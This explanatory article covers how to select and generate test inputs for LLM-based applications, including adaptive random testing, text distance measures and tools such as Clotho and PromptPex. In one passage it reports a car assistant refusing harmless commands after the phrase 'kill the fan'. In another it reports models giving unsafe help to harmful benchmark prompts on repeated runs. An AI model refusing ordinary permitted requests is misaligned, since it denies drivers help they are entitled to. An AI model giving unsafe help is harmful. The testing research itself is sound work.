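# Generating test inputs for LLM applications near known failures and away from known passes

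## What is tested in an LLM application, and what counts as a failing input?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now also components of other software, from customer-service desks to car dashboards. Developers test this software much as they test any other, by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. The inputs are free text, so developers can't try them all and have to choose which ones to test. One idea is to write new inputs that resemble known failures from earlier tests and differ from known passes. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, suggested having another language model write these inputs.

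### Prompt templates and their slots

The application under test is the whole LLM-based program whose behaviour a developer wants to check. Its core is often a prompt template, a fixed set of instructions with slots that the program fills before it sends the text to the model. Yoon and colleagues treat a template as a function that takes the slot values as arguments and returns the model's reply. Their example is a template for replying to invitations, with slots for the invitation, whether the person replying will attend, and a personal message. A test input for that template is one set of values for the slots.

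The running example is an in-car assistant. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) tests several such assistants, some of them industrial systems from BMW, and illustrates the task with the request "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4." A simple prompt template might read, "You help a driver find places. The request is {request}. The places nearby are {places}. Recommend one that meets every condition." The tester supplies the request, and the program fills in the places from a database. A good response names a suitable restaurant and comes with a structured record of it (in the paper's example, Trattoria Pizzeria, Italian, rated 4.5). A bad response might offer a Chinese restaurant, an Italian one rated 3.5, or one that is not in the database.

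Each test costs money to run and to judge. Running it usually takes several paid calls to the model, because one run is not enough to trust, and then a person or a second model has to judge every output. Testing every possible input is impractical. Sorokin and colleagues calculate that eight features of a request, with at least five values each, give over 390,000 combinations, which would take more than 20 days at five seconds per test. Any method for choosing inputs therefore has to economise on its budget, whether that is measured in tests, time or money.

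### Who decides that an output is acceptable

Testers call whatever makes this decision an oracle. The easiest kind to use is a known answer. Yoon and colleagues took tasks with correct answers from public benchmarks, told the model to state its answer in a fixed format, and had a program look for the expected string. That works for arithmetic but not for the restaurant request, because many restaurants may be equally good answers.

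A program can still check part of the restaurant case by comparing the conditions in the request with the fields of the returned record. Sorokin and colleagues do this and add a judge model, a language model that grades the wording of the reply for relevance, directness and whether it offers a next step. Each part yields a score, with 1 the best, and the input counts as failing if either score falls below 0.75. An empty list of places gets a content score of 1 when no suitable restaurant exists. A score that pools several conditions can stay above the threshold even when one of them is unmet, so the choice of threshold partly determines what counts as a failure. Judge models also make mistakes when grading.

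Another kind of oracle, metamorphic testing, checks a relation between the outputs of two related inputs, so it needs no correct answer for either one. For instance, if a driver asks for the same restaurant more politely, the conditions that the recommendation must meet should stay the same. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that a tester writes such a relation once and can then apply it to any number of generated inputs. However, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that known answers expose more faults, although they require laborious labelling by hand. It also reports that a manual check of 937 violated relations found a substantial share of false alarms. Most of these came from the method's limits with natural language, where a rewriting rule may treat two sentences as equivalent when they are not.

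### One input, several runs

The same input can pass on one run and fail on the next. Much of this variation is deliberate, because models usually pick each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, but its output can still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports sending a model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. The replies were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

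This happens because the servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the sum. That small difference can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines also built a version of the software that adds in a fixed order, and with it all 1,000 texts were identical. A tester who uses a model over the internet can't change the server software this way.

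Answers that differ in wording often differ in quality too. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho, 2026) put 41 university questions on data science to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 100 times each. On the hard questions about supervised learning, a single run was about equally likely to give a right answer or to fail.

A label of "pass" or "fail" therefore has to summarise several runs. Yoon and colleagues use the correctness ratio:

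correctness ratio = (number of runs with an acceptable output) / (number of runs, n)

An input passes if its ratio reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.5, and fails otherwise. Suppose a tester sends the restaurant request five times:

| Run | Recommendation | Oracle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Italian, rated 4.5 | accepted |
| 2 | Italian, rated 4.5 | accepted |
| 3 | Italian, rated 3.6 | rejected |
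| 4 | Italian, rated 4.2 | accepted |
| 5 | Chinese, rated 4.7 | rejected |

The ratio is 3/5 = 0.6, so this is a passing input, even though the application would have sent two drivers in five to the wrong place. A stricter measure, pass^k, is meant for cases where such errors are intolerable. Under pass^k, a test case succeeds only if all k runs succeed, so the restaurant request fails. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and checking business software built on LLMs, adopts this measure.

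Five runs can also mislabel an input by chance. If the assistant's true probability of answering this request correctly is 0.6, five runs will produce two or fewer correct answers about 32% of the time, and the input will be labeled as failing. With a single run, the figure would be 40%. More runs would reduce the error but multiply both costs. These errors are a handicap for any method that uses earlier results to choose new inputs, since some of the passes and failures it relies on will be mislabeled.

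### Failures, faults and failure types

Software engineers distinguish failures from faults. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), following an international standard, defines a failure as a system's inability to do what it should within specified limits, and a fault as an error as it appears in the software, which can cause a failure when the system encounters it. For example, if a programmer filters restaurants by rating and types "greater than 4" instead of "at least 4", every restaurant rated exactly 4 will be missing from the results. Those omissions are failures, and correcting the one-character fault fixes them all.

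A prompt has no such character to point to. Suppose the assistant tends to ignore the rating when a driver mentions it in passing. The developer might fix this by adding a sentence or a worked example to the template, switching to a better model, or filtering out low-rated places with ordinary code. The developer can't tell from the failures which of these missing things was "the fault". Yoon and colleagues therefore say that faults in natural-language prompts lack a precise definition, and they count failures instead.

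Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to supply a missing vocabulary for prompt defects in *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems*, which sorts them into six categories, including unclear intent, poor structure and mishandled context. The categories are useful for naming what went wrong but less useful for counting faults, because they also cover vague or malicious text from the user, which an application can receive even if the developer's template is flawless.

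But counting failures alone can mislead, because one cause can make hundreds of inputs fail. *CAFD* (2026), a study of fault detection in neural networks, points out that two test sets with equal numbers of failures may expose very different numbers of causes. A common workaround is to group similar failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Aghababaeyan et al., 2021) clusters inputs that a network got wrong by their shared characteristics and assumes that each cluster has its own cause, an assumption the paper calls an approximation.

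A failure type is a group of failures that share a pattern or cause. Sorokin and colleagues identified six in an assistant that controls a car's lights, windows and heating. They clustered the failures, and a BMW expert read 20 tests from each cluster and recommended merging some. In the most common type, the assistant carried out only part of a request. In a rarer type, it refused harmless commands, apparently because the driver had said "kill the fan".

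### Three ways to obtain inputs

A tester can start from a pool, which is a set of inputs fixed before testing begins, such as a thousand requests logged from real drivers. Selection means choosing which of these inputs to run and in what order. The choice can depend on earlier results, but it is limited to inputs in the pool.

The alternative is to write new inputs. Undirected generation does this without using test results. For example, a tester describes the assistant to a language model and asks for fifty requests. Yoon and colleagues note that some testing tools already offer this, but with no guarantee that the inputs suit the application or differ much from one another. Directed generation uses test results to guide the writing of new inputs. *STELLAR* (2026), the forerunner of the system that Sorokin and colleagues tested, describes each request by features such as cuisine, minimum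 rating and degree of slang. It scores the application's responses and recombines the features of requests that drew poor ones. A language model then turns each new combination into a sentence.

The generator is the language model, or an agent built on one, that writes the test inputs. An input is valid if a real user could send it and the tester has correctly stated the expected behaviour. Because the generator is free to invent requests, it can easily break either condition, for example by asking for a car repair shop that serves Italian food. Logged requests mostly avoid this risk.

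### How far apart are two texts?

A program needs a numerical measure of how closely an input resembles a known failure. One option is to compare their embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow, and cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so texts whose arrows point the same way are at distance 0.

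A cruder option is to ignore meaning and count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or characters. The program counts how often each n-gram occurs in each text and takes the cosine distance between the two lists of counts.

The last measure uses file compression. A compressor saves space by exploiting repetition, so if two texts share material, compressing them together takes less room than compressing them apart. Cilibrasi and Vitányi (2005), in *Clustering by compression*, turned this into the normalized compression distance (NCD):

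NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}) / max{C(x), C(y)}

Here C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined end to end. If x compresses to 100 bytes, y to 120, and xy to 150, the distance is (150 − 100)/120, or about 0.42. For identical texts, the second copy adds almost nothing to the compressed size, so the distance is near 0. For texts with nothing in common, C(xy) is about C(x) + C(y), so the distance is near 1. Real compressors are imperfect, and some give values slightly above 1.

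These measures can disagree badly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Human raters considered the two nearly equivalent, and nine embedding models gave them similarities between 0.82 and 0.95, or distances of at most 0.18. Counting pairs of neighbouring words gives a very different result. The first sentence has six pairs, the second has seven, and they share only "polar bear", so their cosine similarity is 1/√42, about 0.15, and their distance is 0.85. If the first sentence were a known failure, the second would be close to it by the embedding measure but far from it by the word-pair measure.

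Embeddings also don't always track the meaning that matters. All nine models placed the negation of the first sentence at least as close to it as they placed the paraphrase. Embedding models often miss differences in numbers too. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in their number, and only one met the condition. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

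That matters for requests such as "rated minimum 4". Sorokin and colleagues discard near-duplicate test inputs using all-MiniLM-L6-v2, one of the 13 models, which scored 50.2% on single-digit numbers. If two requests differ only in the minimum rating, such a filter would probably discard one as a duplicate, even though the assistant might handle one and fail the other.

### The two rules

Yoon and colleagues start from adaptive random testing (ART), an older method that draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from a reference set of inputs already run. Standard ART puts every executed input in this set, so it moves away from failures as well as passes, on the theory that similar failures point to the same fault. Yoon and colleagues argue that because a fault in a prompt is hard to pin down, several similar failures can be useful for showing a developer the pattern. They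 therefore keep only passing inputs in the reference set, and they tested this approach for selecting inputs from existing pools.

They also proposed that a generator should create inputs far from those that passed and near those that failed. They expected such inputs to be more likely to reveal failures, but left building and testing the generator to future research.

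## Does distance from earlier tests predict which inputs in a pool will fail?

Yoon and colleagues tested the first of their two rules, keeping away from passes, on a pool of benchmark questions with known answers, so they didn't need to build a generator. They used the rule to pick questions one at a time and recorded how soon failures appeared. Failures appeared slightly earlier on average than in a random order with the best distance measure, but much later with a badly matched one. Later experiments that measure distance inside the model rather than between texts did considerably better. Yoon and colleagues did not test the second rule, keeping close to failures, but other researchers have ranked existing tests that way.

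### Adaptive random testing, step by step

ART grew out of the testing of numerical programs. The original version, as Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe it, works as follows:

1. Run one random input and put it in the reference set.
2. Draw a fixed number of random candidates, say ten.
3. For each candidate, find the nearest input in the reference set and note the distance to it.
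4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, add it to the reference set and discard the others.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out or enough failures have turned up.

Suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 100, and the tester has already run 20 and 70. The candidates 25, 48 and 90 lie 5, 22 and 20 away from the nearest number already run, so ART runs 48.

The method assumes that failing inputs lie in contiguous regions, so passing inputs do too. If a fault makes the program fail for every number from 40 to 55, a pass at 20 suggests that 21 will also pass, and a test there would probably be wasted. The assumption has some support for numerical programs. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 study of control functions for nuclear reactors, in which almost every fault caused failures in one connected region. They also describe a pattern in which failures are scattered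 as isolated points and the method would not help, but they consider it much less common. In 12 numerical programs with inserted errors, ART usually reached the first failure with 30–50% fewer tests than random testing.

Chen and Merkel proved in 2008 that no method can reduce the average number of tests that random testing needs to find a failure by more than half, unless it uses information about where the failures are. For example, if the failing region fills 1% of the input space, random testing needs 100 tests on average to hit it. A tester who knows the region's size and shape but not its location can do no better than to lay out a grid of about 100 evenly spaced inputs, so that one of them must fall inside the region, and run them in any order. That takes about 50 tests on average. Known failures supply some information about location, which is a theoretical reason to expect the second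 rule to help once a tester has found a first failure.

Texts aren't numbers, so the method needs another way to measure the distance between them. Chen and colleagues explain that the measure should estimate how likely two inputs are to fail together. Without that connection to failure, ART becomes a slower form of random testing. They suggest listing the features that affect the program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. For the restaurant assistant, two requests that differ only in the minimum rating would be at distance 1, a difference that embeddings tend to miss.

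### Is ART worth its cost?

ART compares every new candidate with every earlier test, so the number of distance calculations grows much faster than the number of tests. With ten candidates per round, 100 tests require about 50,000 calculations, and 10,000 tests require about 500 million. The extra computation hardly matters if the program fails often, since testing ends early. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, objected that the studies reporting good results for ART had used either simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates.

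One study compared random testing with adaptive random testing (ART), which chooses inputs far from earlier tests, by running nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with deliberately inserted faults. On a well-known exercise, a program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while ART took prohibitively long. When the two methods used small test sets of equal size, and the time ART spends computing distances was ignored, ART was only slightly more likely to find a failure.

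Bertrand Meyer's group had developed a version of ART for object-oriented programs. It needed fewer tests than random testing to find a first fault but took 1.6 times as long. In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that a testing method should be judged by the faults it finds in a given time. But he distrusted results from inserted faults, because automatic insertion tends to produce typing mistakes, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, while the faults that matter come from errors in a programmer's reasoning.

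The time spent calculating distances matters less when each test is a call to a language model. Yoon and colleagues measured how long it took to choose 500 inputs from a pool of 1,000 for a task on news texts. It took 67 seconds with compression distance, 44 with sentence embeddings and 9 with n-grams. Sorokin and colleagues used a figure of five seconds per test for their car assistants. At that rate, running the 500 inputs once would take about 42 minutes, so even the slowest measure would add less than 3%. Running each input several times would make that share smaller, and a computer can calculate distances while it waits for the model to reply.

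That answers the complaint about time, but not the finding that ART was barely better than random testing with the same number of tests, which would be just as damaging if computing distances took no time.

### Selection from a pool of prompts

Yoon and colleagues split their method into two algorithms. The first repeatedly draws a sample of candidates from the pool, scores them using the second algorithm, removes the highest-scoring candidate from the pool and runs it. If this continues until the pool is empty, the result is a complete running order. The second algorithm scores each candidate by its distance to the nearest input in the reference set, as in ordinary ART.

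Unlike ordinary ART, this method adds only passing inputs to the reference set, so that testing can turn up similar failures and a developer can see the pattern. In one task, GPT-4o had to sort short descriptions into categories, and it mistook companies for buildings when the description mentioned several locations. Two such failures make it clearer than one does how to fix the problem, for example by adding a sentence to the prompt about how to classify companies.

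Taking failures out of the reference set stops them from repelling candidates, but it does not make them attract any. An example with invented distances makes the difference visible. Three candidates are waiting, and the tester has already seen some passes and some failures:

| Candidate | Distance to nearest pass | Distance to nearest failure | Ordinary ART score | Score with passes only | Pass distance minus failure distance |
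|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0.4** |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | **0.6** | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **0.7** | 0.3 |

Ordinary ART picks B, because A and C are both fairly close to a known failure. With only passes in the reference set, it picks C, which is farthest from any pass. A comes last, even though it is almost identical to a known failure, because distance to failures is not part of the score. Only the score in the last column is higher for candidates near a known failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a score of this kind in robotics, where distance to past successes minus distance to past failures is one of its baselines for predicting that a robot is about to fail. Yoon and colleagues did not try such a score in their experiment.

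### Measuring how early failures appear

Every running order of a pool finds the same failures in the end, so the comparison has to be about how early they appear. The usual measure in research on ordering tests is APFD. The letters originally stood for "average percentage of faults detected", and Yoon and colleagues count failures instead. For n tests, of which m fail, at positions p₁ to pₘ in the order:

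APFD = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / (n × m) + 1 / (2n)

Suppose two tests in a pool of ten fail. If the failures come second and fifth, the score is 1 − 7/20 + 1/20 = 0.70, which is multiplied by 100 to give 70. If they come first and second, the score is 90, the best possible for this pool, and if they come ninth and tenth, it is 10. Random orders average 50.

The formula depends only on the average position of the failures. In a pool of 100, raising APFD by one point means the average failure comes one place earlier. The best possible score falls as failures become more common. If half the pool fails, no order can score above 75. APFD also covers the whole order, including the part that a tester who can run only a few tests never reaches, so two orders with the same score can differ a good deal in how many failures fall in their first 20 tests.

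### What happened on 46 templates

Yoon and colleagues used 46 prompt templates from two public collections. Twenty-six came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks with about 100 inputs each, and were tested on GPT-4o-mini. The other 20 came from the Public Pool of Prompts, with up to 1,000 inputs each, and were tested on GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024. The baseline was a random order. Chance also affects which candidates ART draws, so the researchers repeated each random and ART ordering 100 times on the smaller pools and ten times on the larger ones.

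Ordering inputs by compression distance improved APFD by an average of 7.24% over random order, which scores about 50, so the gain was roughly 3.6 points. In a pool of 100, the average failure came at about position 47 instead of 50. The improvement is statistically significant (p = 0.007) but small and uneven across tasks. APFD was higher than with random order on 29 tasks and lower on 17, and the median gain was just over one point. Three tasks accounted for nearly half of the total net gain. N-grams and sentence embeddings gave no significant improvement.

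The averages conceal large differences in both directions:

| Task | Compression distance | Sentence embeddings | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out where a list of directions leads | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Completing a sequence of brackets | 71.3 | 51.6 | 49.8 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Sorting descriptions into categories | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 45.9 | 59.7 | 52.2 |
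| Logical deduction with three objects | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |

The score for counting objects was 26.1, whereas it would be about 50 if distance were unrelated to failure. The inputs that looked most different from earlier passes and failures tended to be the ones the model got right, so the failures came late in the order. Reversing the order would have given a score of 73.9. Distance was therefore related to failure here, but in the opposite direction to the one the ordering assumed, and a tester can't know that before seeing some results.

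Yoon and colleagues suggest that embeddings do badly where meaning matters little. A string of brackets has no meaning to embed, and two lists of objects may be about the same sort of thing while requiring different sums. Length is another possible explanation, because compression distance tends to be larger for long texts. For example, if a reference text compresses to 100 bytes and two candidates compress to 100 and 200, each sharing 50 bytes' worth of material with it, the shorter candidate is at distance 0.5 and the longer one at 0.75. If longer lists of directions are harder to follow, which seems likely, compression distance would find failures by favouring long inputs. The experiment did not test ordering inputs by length, so its results can't separate the two explanations.

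Another method in the comparison, test set diameter, extends compression distance from pairs of inputs to whole sets. It scored best on 14 tasks, more than any other method, and improved APFD by 7.0% on average. But it took 1,648 seconds to choose 500 inputs, compared with 67 seconds for ART.

Removing failures from the reference set helped a little more. With compression distance, it raised APFD on 32 of the 46 tasks, by 0.96% on average and 9.32% at most. The improvement was statistically significant for every distance measure, so it is probably real, but in a pool of 100 it brings the average failure forward by one place at most. It also reduced the running time from 67 seconds to 47, because there are fewer distances to calculate. A small effect is to be expected, because when most inputs pass, the reference set contains few failures to remove, and candidates close to those failures still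 get no bonus.

### Distance inside the model

Two texts can look alike and still make very different demands on a model, so *Clotho* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares inputs by what happens inside the model when it reads them. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Clotho uses the hidden state of the prompt's last token, taken from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At the last token, the model has read the whole input but has not yet written anything.

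Clotho then learns what passing inputs look like. It fits a Gaussian mixture, a statistical model that describes a set of points as several overlapping clouds, to the hidden states of inputs that passed. For a new input x with hidden state h(x), the mixture gives a density p(h(x)), which is high inside the clouds and low outside them. The score is the surprise:

surprise(x) = −log p(h(x))

A high score means the input is unlike the known passes, so Clotho predicts a failure. This is the first rule with a different kind of distance. Clotho does not use failures to fit the clouds.

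The system chooses most of its labelled examples itself. It usually starts with ten hand-written inputs that the model handles correctly. In each round it picks ten more from the pool for someone to label. Half are inputs that the mixture can't clearly assign to one cloud, and the other half, following ART's rule, are the inputs farthest from everything labelled so far. It stops at 500 labels, on average 5.4% of the pool, and then ranks the remaining inputs.

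Yoon, Kim and colleagues tested Clotho with three small open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B) on eight tasks, including repairing broken data files, correcting spelling and finding errors in code. Given a random failing input and a random passing one, Clotho gave the failing input the higher surprise score about 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. On average, 80.4 of the 100 inputs it ranked highest failed, compared with about 39 in a random 100.

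Using several clouds instead of one helps on some tasks. With a simpler method that measures distance from a single cloud, 73.1% of the top 100 inputs were failures, which is not far behind Clotho. But when Llama had to add up the odd numbers in a list, the simpler method found only 29 failures in its top 100, fewer than the 38 from random selection, while Clotho found 96. The inputs for this task formed several separate clusters in the hidden states, so some inputs that the model handled well were far from the overall centre. On spelling correction, where the inputs formed one large cluster, the simpler method did about as well as Clotho.

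All this requires access to a model's hidden states. A developer who runs an open-weight model can read them, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally don't provide them. Clotho therefore uses a small open model as a stand-in. It scores inputs using the stand-in's hidden states and labels that record whether the stand-in passed, and the proprietary model then runs the inputs ranked first. The method works to the extent that the same inputs are difficult for both models.

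Distance from earlier tests often predicts which inputs will fail. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and found an average of 42.5 failures in the 100 inputs ranked most likely to fail, compared with 18.7 in a random selection. They reported this as a gain of 126.8%. *FailureScope* (2026), a study of 18 models on 1,253 hard tasks, gives a reason to look beyond the text of an input. It found that a record of which models fail on a task is a better guide for grouping failures than the task's wording.

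One model's scores can also completely fail to predict another model's failures. On repairing data files, Mistral's scores predicted its own results well but had no correlation with GPT-4o mini's. The 500 inputs that Mistral's scores ranked highest contained 7.9 failures for GPT-4o mini, compared with 14.9 under random selection. On adding odd numbers, selecting inputs for GPT-4o mini with Gemma's scores found 103.4 failures, about the same as the 103.3 found at random, while Llama's scores found 242.1. A developer would have to choose the stand-in model before knowing whether its scores would help.

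Clotho's advantage over the text distances is hard to summarize in one number, because the tasks and models differ and Clotho uses 500 labels before it ranks any inputs. The pools were also large, from 6,000 to about 20,500 inputs. A developer with 300 logged requests could label all of them and still have too few labels for Clotho to start ranking.

### Spreading out is different from aiming

ART spreads tests across the input space, and it is also based on the assumption that unexplored areas contain more failures. An experiment by Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, helps to separate these two ideas. They compared 13 ways of choosing 200 tests for 17 language models that classify computer code. Some methods spread their choices evenly over a range of risk scores, and others concentrated on inputs with high scores.

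Spreading tests evenly gave the best estimate of a model's accuracy, but it found hardly any more failures than random choice. On a task about detecting poor-quality code, both methods found about 80 failures in 200 tests, while concentrating tests on high-risk inputs found up to 126. The risk score behind that result was the distance from an input to the nearest training example of the class the model predicted, divided by the distance to the nearest example of any other class. An input scores high if it is far from examples that support the model's answer and close to examples that contradict it. This resembles the two rules combined, although the examples are training data rather than earlier passes and failures.

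The ratio was not always the best choice. On detecting security vulnerabilities, one selection method found about 75 failures when guided by the ratio and about 95 when guided by the model's uncertainty about its answer. Asgari and colleagues conclude that how well these methods work depends heavily on the task and the model. Their measures apply only to models that choose from a fixed list of labels, so they can't be used directly on an assistant that writes free text.

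### Ranking by similarity to past failures

An earlier version of the second rule comes from testing conventional software. Development teams rerun large collections of tests whenever the code changes, and a simple way to order them is to start with those that have failed before. A new or slightly altered test has no past results, so Noor and Hemmati (2015), in *Test Case Analytics*, proposed giving it a risk score if it resembles a test that failed in the past. They measure resemblance by comparing execution traces, which record what the program did during each test.

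*Test Prioritization in Continuous Integration Environments* (2018) studied projects in which developers merge and test changes continually. It found that using earlier failures to order tests is effective and takes little effort, and that also favouring tests that differ from one another improves the order further. Diversity alone was useful at the start, before any history was available. This suggests that a tester of a new application, who has no known failures to stay close to, could begin with diversity and add closeness to failures once some are found.

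However, execution traces help little with a prompt template. Every request to the restaurant assistant goes through the same few lines of code and the same model, so the traces of a pass and a failure look alike. Testers have to measure similarity using the text or the model's hidden states instead.

The most direct evidence on language models comes from Broadwater and Broadwater's *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026). They took 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and counted a reply as a failure if the model gave unsafe help. They ran each prompt five times, then another 150 times. With Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the first five runs, but 790 of them (16.0%) failed at least once in the next 150. For Gemma 3n E4B, the corresponding figure was 214 of 5,610 (3.8%).

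The question was whether the first five runs could have shown where these hidden failures were. The researchers ranked the apparently safe prompts in several ways and looked at the top tenth of each ranking. The figures show how many times more hidden failures it contained than a random tenth:

| Ranking | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest prompt first | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Similarity to the five nearest prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
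| Share of failures among the 20 nearest prompts | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Trained classifier using embeddings and text features | 2.54 | 1.87 |

Simple similarity to known failures predicted new failures almost as well as a trained classifier did. Near-duplicates can't explain this, because the comparisons excluded prompts with the same underlying intent. Length can't explain it for Qwen either, since the longest prompts failed less often than average, but for Gemma, length predicted failures nearly as well as similarity did.

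The third row comes closest to testing both rules, because passing neighbours lower a prompt's score and failing neighbours raise it. This ranking did slightly worse than similarity to failures alone for Qwen and slightly better for Gemma. Broadwater and Broadwater caution that their statistics can't establish which ranking is better, so it is still unclear whether knowing which prompts passed helps a tester who already knows which failed.

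Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to applications like the restaurant assistant. The study counts a prompt that fails once in 150 runs as a hidden failure, but that prompt's correctness ratio is above 0.99, so it would be a passing input by Yoon and colleagues' definition. The judge model's verdicts also matched a human's on only 80% of 200 sampled replies, and some of the mistakes may depend on the prompt's subject, which would make similar prompts appear to fail together.

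Even for Qwen, where the result was strong, similarity to known failures was an imperfect predictor. About six in ten of the prompts in the most similar tenth did not fail once in 150 runs, and that tenth contained only 24% of the hidden failures.

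## How do language models write test inputs before any result is known?

The developer of a new application has no failures to aim at, and may have no logged requests to select from either. A language model can still write test inputs if it has other material to work from. For the restaurant assistant, that could be any of the following:

| Material | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | The instruction to recommend a place that meets every condition |
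| Written specification | A requirement to tell the driver when no place fits |
| Documents | The database of places, or a restaurant guide |
| Example inputs | Ten requests that the developer typed by hand |
| List of features | Cuisine, minimum rating, politeness, spelling mistakes |
| Exploratory conversations | Records of another model trying out the assistant |

The tests written this way also supply the first passes and failures, which directed generation needs before it can begin.

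### One prompt and two inputs

The simplest generator is a model with a single prompt. The one below uses two instructions from *STELLAR*, a limit of 12 words and a demand that requests sound human:

> You are a driver talking to an in-car assistant that recommends places nearby. Write ten different requests for a restaurant. Each must include a type of food and a minimum rating, use at most 12 words and sound like a real person. After each request, list the type of food and the minimum rating that a correct answer must have.

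Two of the ten requests might be:

- "Find me a Thai place rated at least 4.5, please."
- "Any decent tacos round here? Nothing under four stars."

The last sentence of the prompt supplies the oracle's conditions, such as "Mexican, 4" for the second request. That request is probably the harder one, because the driver never names a cuisine. But the prompt has no instruction to use indirect wording, so the generator may not use it again. If the assistant fails on the second request, the prompt stays the same, so the next ten requests are no more likely to resemble that failure than the first ten were.

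### From a prompt template to rules and tests

Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues (2025), in *PromptPex*, divide the work into smaller steps. Their tool, PromptPex, starts from the developer's prompt template. One of their examples is a prompt that takes a sentence and a word from it, and asks for the word's part of speech as a short tag. The tool uses a language model at each step:

1. Extract an input specification, which describes valid inputs. Here, the word must be a single word from the sentence.
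2. Extract output rules, each of which a judge can check separately. One rule is that the output must contain only the tag.
3. Write the opposite of each rule. The inverse of that rule calls for the tag together with its full name.
4. For every rule and every inverse rule, write inputs that fit the input specification and seem likely to produce the output that the rule describes.

The inverse rules are meant to provoke violations. One of them led the generator to write a sentence containing "play", which can be a noun or a verb, so the model might return two tags instead of one. For the restaurant assistant, a rule might be "recommend exactly one place" and its inverse "recommend several places". The generator could then write the request "Pizza or sushi, I can't decide, but at least four stars."

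The developer can read and edit the rules before any test runs, which sometimes exposes a gap in the prompt. The part-of-speech prompt, for instance, doesn't specify whether "ice cream" counts as one word. PromptPex handles only prompts with a single input and no conversation, so it could write the driver's request but not an accompanying list of nearby places.

Sharma and colleagues compared the tool with a baseline in which the same model, GPT-4o, wrote tests from one carefully revised prompt. That prompt also asked for valid, varied and challenging inputs, including edge cases. Their first experiment used eight prompt templates and four models. The figures show the share of tests whose output broke the template's instructions:

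| Model under test | Baseline | PromptPex, all tests | From rules | From inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 13% | 4% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 16% | 28% | 24% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 51% | 48% | 56% |

On average, PromptPex's tests failed 5.5 percentage points more often than the baseline's. More than half of that gain came from one template, which extracts names and topics from a text. Averaged over the four models, tests from the inverse rules failed 30% of the time, compared with 21% for tests from the rules and 20% for the baseline. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from trying to provoke a violation rather than from covering each rule, although both kinds of test did well with GPT-4o mini. In a later version of the experiment, with 22 templates, PromptPex again found more failures than the baseline.

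The judge model in these experiments received the template and the output but not the input, so it could detect a badly formatted answer but not a wrong one. If the restaurant assistant answered a request for Italian food with a correctly formatted recommendation for a Chinese restaurant, the judge could not detect the error. Each test also ran only once per model, so some of the failures may have been due to chance.

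### What developers can set in current tools

Two widely used testing tools have built-in test generation. promptfoo's *Dataset generation* describes a command that reads the developer's prompt templates and any existing tests, then writes new values for the templates' slots. In its example, a travel-guide template has a slot for a location, which the existing tests fill with San Francisco, Wyoming, Kyoto and the Great Barrier Reef. The user can choose the model that writes the tests, the number of personas (imagined users) and the number of tests for each persona. The user can also add free-text instructions, such as "Consider edge cases related to international travel".

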